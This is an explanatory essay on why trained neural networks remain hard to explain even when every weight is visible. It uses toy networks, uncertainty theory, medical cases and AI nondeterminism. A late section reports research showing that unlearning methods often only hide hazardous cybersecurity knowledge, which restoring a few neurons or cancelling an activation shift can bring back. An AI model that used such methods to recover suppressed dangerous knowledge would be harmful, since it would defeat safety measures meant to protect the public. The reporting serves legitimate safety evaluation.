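# The opacity of trained neural networks, and whether it is uncertainty in principle or a limit of human comprehension

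## What is hidden in a neural network whose every number can be read?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units and depends on a long list of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets each number by repeatedly making small changes until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. Networks trained this way recognise images, help doctors diagnose disease and generate the text of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

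Anyone with a trained neural network can copy it, read every number in it and run it on any input. But nobody can fully explain why a large network produces the outputs it does. Philosophers and computer scientists call this opacity, and they disagree about its source. The science may be unfinished, human minds may be too limited, the limits may apply to any reasoner, or there may be no single right explanation. Deciding among these possibilities requires some understanding of what a network is and what remains unknown once all its numbers are known.

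### A network small enough to work by hand

Training determines the network's parameters, or weights, which then stay fixed while people use the network. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias (also a parameter), and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which, unlike the weights, changes with the input. A common choice for the function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. A forward pass computes the activations in order, from input to output.

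Take a network with two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network has eight parameters: four input weights (all 1), two biases (0 and −1), and two output weights (1 and −2). If each input is either 0 or 1, there are four possible forward passes.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
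| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, a function logicians call "exclusive or". All the arithmetic is visible, and a schoolchild could fill in the table. But "exclusive or" is a description that a reader adds on recognising the pattern, and it does not appear among the eight parameters or the activations.

A fuller explanation also covers what each neuron does. The neuron h1 counts how many inputs are on. The neuron h2 stays at zero unless both are on, in which case the weight of −2 cancels the count of 2. Researchers would call "both inputs are on" a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents internally, in one neuron here and across many in other cases. They would call the two neurons and their connections a circuit, which is a part of a network (here, all of it) whose features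 and connections together carry out an identifiable task. Interpretability is research that tries to explain what a trained model has learned and why it gives its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability does this by reverse-engineering the internal computation, much as above. Real networks are harder to explain this way, partly because many of their neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

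The explanation "exclusive or" is also correct only for the four binary inputs. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.5, the network outputs 1, which has nothing to do with logic. In general, the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. It rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 as the sum reaches 2, and keeps falling after that. This tent-shaped curve describes the network for every input. Two people with different uses in mind could therefore read the same eight numbers and give different correct descriptions.

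Now suppose we triple h1's input weights and divide its output weight by three, so that h1 = max(0, 3·x1 + 3·x2) and y = h1/3 − 2·h2. For inputs 1 and 1, h1 is now 6 instead of 2, but a third of 6 is 2, so the output is still 0. The output is also unchanged for every other input, because max(0, 3z) always equals 3·max(0, z). The network therefore computes the same function even though three of its eight parameters have changed. Any positive factor works as well as 3, so infinitely many lists of weights compute this function. Swapping the two neurons produces still more such lists. A layer of ten neurons has 10! possible orders, or over 3.5 million. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, the philosopher Søgaard uses a count of this kind to show how hard it can be even to decide whether two networks have learned the same function. An explanation has to capture what all these lists have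 in common, which a reader who studies only one of them may not see.

### Where the numbers come from

Training can arrive at the −2 without anyone knowing what it is for. Suppose this weight starts at −1. For inputs 1 and 1, the output is then 2 − 1 = 1, but the correct output is 0. A loss function measures this error. If the loss is the square of the difference, it is 1 here. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, which is 2 × 1 (the error) × 1 (the activation of h2) = 2. The procedure moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, say a tenth of the slope, from −1 to −1.2. The output drops to 0.8 and the loss to 0.64. If the other weights stay fixed, each further step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the weight approaches −2.

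Real training adjusts all the weights together over many examples, using backpropagation to compute the slopes. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes it as an automated search for a function f̂ that approximates the unknown function behind the data. The search tries to minimize the average loss, E[L(f̂(X), Y)], over inputs X and desired outputs Y drawn from the training distribution. This procedure uses errors and slopes and contains no instructions for counting or cancelling, even when the finished network does both. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

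Training a neural network involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, call only the trained network opaque. They find nothing mysterious in the training algorithm, since first-year students of machine learning often write their own version of backpropagation. Søgaard argues that even a network with two parameters is opaque in its history, because each value reflects hundreds or perhaps millions of examples in a random order that nobody recorded. Both claims can be true, since one can know the procedure perfectly and still be unable to trace a particular weight back to the examples that shaped it.

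### What the printout would contain

A large language model repeats operations like these using tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of block. Attention blocks carry information from one position in the text to another. The other kind works on each position separately. In the original design that Barez and colleagues describe, it computes W2·max(0, W1·h + b1) + b2, where h is a list of incoming activations, W1 and W2 are grids of weights, and b1 and b2 are lists of biases. The two-neuron network uses the same formula, with a two-by-two grid of ones for W1, (0, −1) for b1, (1, −2) for W2 and zero for b2.

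Every weight in a deep network can be inspected, however many billions there are, and a computer can carry out the whole calculation. In this "straightforwardly mathematical sense", Duede writes, deep networks are fully transparent. Søgaard likewise says that everything in a forward pass is explicit and could, in theory, be printed out. Neither of them expects the printout to explain much. Duede says that an interpretation is missing, because in general nobody can restate the network's formula in terms of the thing it is about so that a person can see how the parts contribute to the output.

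A comparison by Duede and Davey suggests that the quantity of numbers in a neural network is not the only obstacle to understanding it. In 1977 the mathematicians Appel and Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took over a month. No human can survey the proof step by step, but Appel and Haken could say what their program was doing at any point, because it followed the method they would have followed by hand. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network trained to distinguish graphs that can be coloured with four colours from graphs that cannot. It has never made a mistake in testing, and after a minute or so it classifies all 1,834 cases as four-colourable. An observer might be able to tell which case the network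 was processing, but not how the network was evaluating it.

Appel and Haken's calculation and a trained network's are both far too long to check by hand, but only Appel and Haken's follows a method that anyone knows. Søgaard nevertheless attributes the opacity of networks to their size, and reports that he found no example in the literature of a small model whose predictions experts could not explain. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because he measures size by the number of parameters, not the number of steps. Appel and Haken's calculation took a great many steps, but it followed rules that two people had devised and written down, whereas any rules in a trained network are spread across its billions of weights.

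### Closed boxes and open ones

People use the phrase "black box" for two largely unrelated situations. In one, a company lets outsiders reach a model only through an interface, so they can send text and get text back but cannot see the weights or activations. Barez and colleagues point out that research on internal mechanisms needs access to the activations and the ability to intervene on them, which black-box deployments often do not offer. In the other, the company's engineers have all the numbers, as does anyone who downloads a model with published weights, but they still cannot explain what the model does.

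A person who could only query the two-neuron network would know its behaviour on all binary inputs after four queries, without learning whether h1 had input weights of 1 or of 3. A person who had only the list of weights, and who never thought of "exclusive or", would know every weight without recognising the function the network computes.

In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) lists as intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. Intentional opacity arises when someone conceals a system's workings from the people it affects. Illiterate opacity comes from a lack of technical training, so only specialists understand the workings. Intrinsic opacity affects specialists too. Burrell traced it to a mismatch between machine learning's mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands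 of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

Disclosure removes secrecy, and teaching can remedy a lack of training. An expert with full access still faces the mismatch, and the philosophical argument is almost entirely about that. Burrell's wording leans towards a limit of human comprehension, since it places the difficulty in the relation between the mathematics and the human mind. Experts cannot explain a network today, but the claim that people will never be able to needs its own evidence.

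A network's computation is easier to inspect than a person's. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses the condition in Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, he suspects that she based the diagnosis on them. Mary may be unaware of any such bias, and nobody can read the computation in her brain to find out. If a network had made the diagnosis, an investigator could at least record every activation, change some of them and see whether the diagnosis changed.

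### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training, and asks what skilled people can still fail to know about a program when they have full access to it, including every number. She distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and data.

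Her examples from ordinary scientific software show that each kind can fail by itself. Climate models accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the model work but have no theoretical motivation, until nobody can state clearly what algorithm the whole model follows. Cosmologists had two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, for computing the same quantity, and were unaware of errors in the code until a team compared the two sets of results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope hanging from a high-altitude balloon and corrupt the data, which no study of the algorithm or the code would reveal.

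For the two-neuron network, "exclusive or" belongs to the functional level, and the account of counting and cancelling belongs to the structural level. Tripling the weights of h1 changes some structural detail but not the function. Creel allows that someone with a deep network's weights and an input image could trace each neuron's response and so predict the classification, at least if the network is fairly small. In that sense, they would know how the code works. But the trace would not show why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, so the network would still lack functional transparency. Duede applies Creel's levels more strictly and argues that deep networks lack structural transparency too, because it is unclear how the weights implement the algorithm the network has learned. His reading seems to better fit her definition of structural transparency,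 which requires understanding how the code produces the result, not just being able to follow it.

Creel argues that tracing a computation step by step may not be enough to understand it. Paul Humphreys, who defines opacity by what a given person does not know about a process at a given time, once suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a human to examine each step. Creel answers that examining a long program this way could take longer than a human life, and that someone who finished might still not understand how the steps work together to produce the result. Following one input to its output also reveals little about the next input, and the possible inputs are endless. Predicting what the system will do with new inputs, or finding the source of an unexpected output, requires knowing how its parts are related.

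## Is the uncertainty chance, missing information or unfinished reasoning?

The opacity of a trained network has more in common with unfinished reasoning than with chance or missing information. A person who cannot predict what the network will do with a new input is like a pupil halfway through a long multiplication, who does not know the answer although the two numbers on the page already determine it. A gambler, by contrast, does not know how the dice will land, and a doctor waiting for a blood test lacks a piece of information. Machine learning has standard names for these last two kinds of uncertainty.

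### Chance and missing information

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, and more information is not supposed to reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the observer does not know. The same uncertainty can count as either type, depending on what information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most people treat as pure chance. Someone who knew the coin's complete physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the uncertainty would then count as epistemic.

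Opacity is epistemic in the broad sense that it involves not knowing something. But machine learning researchers tend to use "epistemic" more narrowly. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) quotes the field's most-cited definition, from a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal: "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". *Machine Learning* (2025), a review comparing how physicists and machine learning researchers use the term, adds that the uncertainty usually concerns the model's parameters after training. Suppose someone trains a network to recognise skin cancer from fifty photographs. Many different sets of weights would fit those photographs equally well but disagree about the next patient. Fifty thousand photographs would rule most of them out.

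Someone trying to explain a finished network, by contrast, knows its parameters exactly, because they are all in the file. Training on more photographs would produce another list of weights, which might give more accurate diagnoses but would probably be just as hard to explain.

The usual mathematical measure misses opacity as well. It splits the total uncertainty about an answer Y, given the data D, into two parts:

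H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

Here J stands for the unknown facts that govern the answers, and H is entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin flip and zero for a certainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain after learning J. The second is the epistemic part, the amount by which learning J would reduce the uncertainty. Suppose Y is the output of a network that involves no randomness, and the observer has the weights and the input. Only one output is possible, so the entropy is zero and both parts are zero. By this measure, the owner of a large language model has no uncertainty about what it will do, because the measure assumes that anyone who has the premises also has every conclusion that follows from them.

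Young shows that the definition and the measure can conflict even for predictions about the world, the use they were designed for. In his example, a hidden coin flip J determines the answers to one type of question, but all the training data comes from another type, whose answers are unrelated coin flips. Under the measure, all the uncertainty about J is epistemic, yet more training data would not reduce it, while a single observation of the first type would remove it. Young concludes that it makes no sense to call an uncertainty reducible without saying how it could be reduced. This applies to opacity, because more observations of patients or coins do not reduce it, but analysis of the network might.

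### Switching off the randomness

Language models add some chance of their own. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. This is the main reason two people who ask ChatGPT the same question get different answers. But the draws come from a pseudorandom number generator, and an operator can repeat them by reusing the generator's starting number, or seed. The operator can also set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token.

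In practice, the answers can still vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in eight.

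The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first sum, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the service is. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

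More recent work shows that full determinism is harder than this but achievable. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, require that the same prompt and the same sampler state always produce the same scores, down to the last bit, on a given model and configuration. They tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, and every version they tried produced some mismatches on one small model from the Gemma family. Their own program passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they supply a computer-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, it always will. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) extends the idea to different types of chip by fixing the order of addition for all of them.

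*LLM-42* (2026) reports that few companies do this except for debugging and verification, and that a single request needing deterministic treatment can cut the output of a whole batch by 56 per cent. So the randomness remains in most deployed systems because removing it costs money.

Removing the randomness makes experiments on the network easier because runs can be repeated, but it does not make the network less opaque. A thousand identical biographies of Feynman are as hard to explain as eighty different ones. The proof by Qin and colleagues also shows how little determinism has to do with understanding. The part on their program's scheduling and memory treats each operation on the chip as an unspecified function, so that part would apply equally to an untrained network with random weights.

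### Answers that nobody has worked out

With randomness turned off, a language model is a fixed function from prompts to texts. Anyone with the weights has all the information needed to determine its behaviour, but can still be uncertain about it. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. It arises because nobody has done the reasoning or because nobody can.

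A standard example of uncertainty from unfinished reasoning is a digit of pi that nobody has computed, such as the 10^30th decimal digit. The definition of pi determines the digit, so it is not random, and only the calculation is missing. No observation of the world would help to find it.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and consider only prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long. There are 100,000^1000 of these, or 10^5000. We can find the model's response to any one of them by running the model on it. We might also ask whether any of these prompts would make the model output a particular credit card number from its training data. The weights determine this answer just as firmly, since such a prompt either exists or does not, but we cannot try every prompt. A billion billion computers, each testing a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang, would have tested fewer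 than 10^54.

Testing a sample is of limited help. If a million randomly chosen prompts fail to produce the number, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million prompts would produce it. But three millionths of 10^5000 prompts is 3 × 10^4994, and someone trying to extract a credit card number would not choose prompts at random.

Reasoning can sometimes answer a question about a huge number of inputs by covering all of them at once. The two-neuron network that computes "exclusive or" accepts infinitely many inputs, yet a few lines of algebra show that its output never exceeds 1, the peak of its tent-shaped curve. Nobody has a similar argument for the credit card question in a large model, and results in complexity theory give reasons to doubt that we can always find one.

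It can be sensible to give a probability to something that the weights have already settled, even though ordinary probability theory does not allow it in any useful way. The theory assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from what is known and 0 to everything that contradicts it, so the probability that the 10^30th digit of pi is a 7 must be either 0 or 1, and nobody can say which. Most people would still say one in ten, and betting shows why this is sensible. If a ticket pays a dollar when the digit is a 7, ten cents is a reasonable price. Someone who regularly paid twenty cents for such tickets, on many different digits, would probably lose money, because each digit from 0 to 9 appears about equally often in the part of pi computed so far.

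In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical theory. They imagine a market in mathematical claims, where a share pays a dollar if the claim is true and its price serves as the claim's probability. The traders are all the strategies a computer can carry out in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The prices count as good probabilities if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can set prices this way. The price of the claim that a distant digit of pi is 7, for example, approaches ten cents unless some trader can find a pattern in the digits. The algorithm is much too slow to use and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so a company cannot use it to work out how likely its model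 is to reveal a credit card number. But the theory gives a clear meaning to the claim that there is a 5 per cent chance that a suitable prompt exists, even though whether one exists is not random.

### What the model will do, why it did it, and whether it is right

Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a mole as melanoma. A doctor might wonder how it would classify other photographs, why it classified this one as melanoma, and whether the pattern it used indicates cancer. Logical uncertainty describes the first question well, because the weights determine every output and the doctor has not run the network on every photograph.

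Unfinished reasoning is only part of the uncertainty when the doctor asks why the model gave its diagnosis. Running the network completes the reasoning in one sense, because it derives the output from the weights, but as Creel's argument about tracing shows, this may explain very little. Even a complete table of the model's replies to all 10^5000 prompts would not explain any of them. Some questions about reasons are purely mathematical. For example, one more run will show whether the diagnosis would have changed if a certain neuron had been set to zero. Other questions require a description in terms that a doctor can use, and more than one such description may fit the weights, just as "exclusive or" and the tent-shaped curve were both correct for the two-neuron network.

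No calculation with the weights can settle whether the pattern really indicates cancer, so doctors have to take biopsies. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls this link uncertainty, a lack of evidence for the link between a model and the phenomenon that people use it to study. It is ordinary missing information, and it can remain even when a model is completely transparent.

### Does opacity stop people from learning about the world?

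Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding phenomena with neural networks is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. Her first example is a model that is hardly opaque. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other type. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin could stay where it was with only 30 per cent of its neighbours of its own type. The rules are easy to follow, but they showed only how segregation could arise. They did not explain why real cities were segregated until researchers found evidence, years later, that people's preferences about neighbours do influence where they move.

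Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles. Decades of dermatology already connect a mole's appearance with cancer, so she thinks doctors can learn from the network why some moles need a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, was trained on the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 diseases. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of the tests did not distinguish the patients who would develop it. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of the causes of disease. The last network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but its guesses also depended on grooming and on how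 people pose for profile pictures. Since the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that differences in link uncertainty must explain why people can learn more from some than from others.

The comparison shows that link uncertainty matters, but it cannot show that opacity does not matter, because opacity is the same in all three cases. Sullivan herself accepts that a network would give little understanding if people knew nothing at all about how it works. She also recommends saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, for catching problems such as a classifier that distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. In that case, reducing the opacity reveals that the link is bad.

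Beisbart (2025) replies to her directly in *Digging deeper with deep learning*. His main example is a group of networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading physics-based model, although their developers used almost no meteorology. He writes out a forecast as an argument. The first premise gives today's temperatures and pressures, the second is that the atmosphere behaves according to the network's function, and the conclusion is tomorrow's weather. The second premise may be true, but it is not recognisably a law, a cause or a mechanism. It might break down into parts that are, but nobody can tell without a better description of what the network does with its input, and Beisbart calls opacity "the central reason" for this. A conventional weather simulation also takes far too many steps for anyone to follow, but its programmers built the equations of fluid motion into it,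 so they know that it contains an explanation.

On this view, the link can be strong, in that the network reliably tracks correlations, even if scientists do not know why the weather turned out as it did. Beisbart considers an apparent counterexample, in which researchers trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's laws of motion, so he describes the case as "explanation in, explanation out".

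He agrees with Sullivan that people can learn about the world from a model without looking inside it. In one study he discusses, researchers ran a machine learning model of the climate with and without human influences, and it reproduced the observed warming only with those influences. This is evidence that people are causing at least some of the warming. The evidence depends on the model getting the correlations right and on the researchers having left out no important cause. They can know they haven't left one out only if they already understand a good deal about the climate.

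AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is a useful test of both views. Experimenters had determined about 170,000 structures by 2020, and AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million. Biologists use many of these predictions without checking them in a laboratory. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* argues that the predictions are scientific knowledge because they are reliable and scientists treat them like experimental results. This supports Sullivan to some extent, since opacity has not stopped people from learning the shapes of proteins. But scientists still do not know the general principle by which a chain of amino acids folds into its shape. As Beisbart would expect, a good link has given them the shapes without revealing that principle.

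The same paper makes the bolder claim that AlphaFold's internal principle of folding is scientific knowledge, even though it is "strongly opaque", meaning that no human knows it or has any way of reaching it. This assumes that AlphaFold has learned a real principle and that humans cannot reach it, and successful predictions establish neither. AlphaFold may rely on shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold in nature, a possibility the paper acknowledges but sets aside. Even if it has learned a real principle, the fact that nobody has extracted it yet does not show that it can't be extracted.

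### What a confidence score leaves open

Many models attach a confidence score to each answer. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that, for example, 90 per cent of answers with a score of 90 per cent are correct. Calibration is valuable, but it does not fully get around opacity, because it does not fully answer any of the doctor's questions about the mole.

The confidence score comes closest to measuring uncertainty about whether the answer is right, but it describes a group of cases and not the individual patient. Suppose a network gives 1,000 diagnoses, each with 90 per cent confidence. It is right in 880 of 900 cases at the hospital where its developers trained it, and in 20 of 100 cases elsewhere. The score is perfectly calibrated overall, because 900 of the 1,000 diagnoses are correct, but it is badly misleading for every patient at the other hospitals.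 Calibration does not require knowledge of the subject. Young cites a 1998 proof that a forecaster can achieve it against an opponent who chooses the outcomes.

Other measures of confidence have similar weaknesses. One popular method trains several networks and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In one of Young's experiments, the disagreement shrank about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty stayed the same. The networks came to agree because of how he trained them, not because they had learned the answer.

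A confidence score also reveals little about what the model will do with other inputs, because it applies only to an answer the model has already given. A model that does well on average over a million tested prompts can still reply badly to one of the remaining 10^5000. The score doesn't explain the answer either. Two networks could both classify a mole as cancerous with 90 per cent confidence, one because of the mole's ragged border and the other because a dermatologist had placed a ruler next to it in the photograph.

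## What does a user of an unexplained model not know, and when does that matter?

A user of an unexplained model does not know which of several possible mechanisms produces its answers. One network might classify moles by whether their borders are ragged, and another by whether there is a ruler in the photograph. The two could disagree about a ragged mole with no ruler beside it. A doctor using one of these networks cannot tell which she has until someone tests it on such a photograph. Her ignorance does no harm as long as the photographs resemble those used to test the network, or she checks its answers by other means. Much of the dispute about opacity concerns how often either condition holds.

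### Different mechanisms behind the same test results

The two-neuron network that computes "exclusive or" shows how tests can fail to separate mechanisms. Call it network A. It adds its two inputs, and its output is a tent-shaped function of the sum. Network B also has two neurons, but it subtracts:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

One of two networks outputs the distance between its two inputs. A tester who tries every combination of 0 and 1 gets the same four results from both, but the networks differ on other inputs.

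| x1 | x2 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Adding the last two rows to the test would distinguish A from B, but other rivals would remain. Suppose someone gives network A three more neurons, which add the following amount to its output, where s is the sum of the inputs:

1000 × [max(0, s − 1.2) − 2·max(0, s − 1.3) + max(0, s − 1.4)]

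This amount is zero unless s lies between 1.2 and 1.4. When s is 1.3, it raises the output from 0.7 to 100.7. None of the six tests in the table has a sum in that range, so the altered network passes them all. However many inputs the tester tries, a spike like this could fit in the gaps between them.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one account of what produced it. A user loses nothing by not knowing whether she has Network A or the version with h1's weights rescaled, because both give the same output for every input. Not knowing the mechanism can harm her if the possible mechanisms agree on the tests but disagree on an input she encounters later.

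The existence of rivals does not show that training produces them. It would be strange for a network to learn a spike between 1.2 and 1.4 from data that contained no trace of it. We need evidence to know whether real models pass their tests by mechanisms that fail in use, and some of the best-known evidence comes from a model that was easy to read.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). The project compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. The best neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up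 a fixed number of points for each risk factor, scored 0.77.

The researchers also trained a model made of readable rules on the same data. One of its rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent such patients home would have denied them the care that made their risk low.

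Testing the network on patients left out of its training data would not have exposed this problem. Those patients came from the same hospitals, where the ones with asthma had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk did better on the test. The test measured how well a model predicted deaths under existing treatment, but the hospitals wanted to know who would be safe at home. The test lacked patients with both asthma and pneumonia whom doctors had sent home, and no doctor would send such patients home just to test a model.

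The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the asthma rule too, because it had learned from the same records, but nobody found the rule inside it. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that the readable model had not revealed, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower score. Years later, Caruana and colleagues built a model that adds up a separate curve for each risk factor and some terms for pairs of factors, and trained it on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did other conditions, including chronic lung disease, probably for the same reason.

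The readable model had the same flaw, so opacity did not cause it. In Sullivan's terms, the link between the model and the world was bad. But the readable model stated the bad link as a written rule, and the doctors recognised the problem because they already knew something about asthma.

### Models that seemed to have forgotten

In a more recent case, researchers did look inside language models. "Unlearning" means retraining a finished model so that it loses some dangerous knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Developers usually check the result with an exam. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a widely used one, with multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also introduced an unlearning method that lowered models' scores on the exam while preserving their general abilities. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, as Time's *Researchers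 Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* pointed out. But Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which helped create the exam, told the magazine that a sufficiently low score makes it "very likely" that a system is safe.

A low score could have at least two causes. The knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the weights but something stops the model from using it in the exam. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) investigated which was true of publicly available models that had gone through unlearning. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

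Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the study tested 23 models on the exam's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. In the standard version, where a model picks A, B, C or D, accuracy fell towards chance after unlearning. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

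This comparison needs access to a model's probabilities but not to its neurons, so a better exam can find some of what the usual one misses without examining the model's insides. The neurons help explain why the scores fell. Under the methods that did best on the standard exam, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity but stayed weak on other text. Their activity disrupted how the models calculated the answer, much as the spike disrupts network A over a narrow range of sums. Under four other methods, the models seemed to work out the answer in their middle layers and then suppress it near the output, which also damaged their handling of unrelated text.

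Shone and Dunlap tested these accounts by intervening in the models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, one of the models has about 460,000 neurons, and in several models returning only a few dozen to their earlier state made some of the lost answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Restoring the few dozen probably did not put the knowledge itself back, because there is evidence that models spread each fact over many neurons. Another experiment in the same report avoids this doubt because it only removed something. Two unlearning methods had shifted the models' internal signals in a particular direction whenever the text concerned cybersecurity. Cancelling that shift raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. Cancelling a single shift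 could hardly supply hundreds of answers, so most of them must still have been in the weights.

The result probably extends beyond these 23 models. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined 398 public models that had gone through eight kinds of unlearning. In most of them, including models that passed the standard tests, the target knowledge remained far more accessible internally than in comparison models that had never trained on it. Retained knowledge can also show up in a model's answers. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asked about other such facts, which the models could not have deduced from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its original level.

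Shone and Dunlap did not measure whether the models would be much use to a hacker. Inc. Russia points out that the results also do not show that complete removal is impossible. How much the hidden knowledge matters depends on who has the model. If users can only type questions into a website, a model that cannot express an answer may be nearly as safe as one that does not contain it. But the two are very different for someone who has downloaded the weights and can change a few dozen neurons, and a low exam score does not distinguish them.

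### Is a good track record enough?

Many people would reply that a reliable model needs no explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, with good reason, because it worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses this example to argue that medicine should demand careful evidence of accuracy before it demands explanations. He adds that theories about how a disease or a drug works are often incomplete or wrong.

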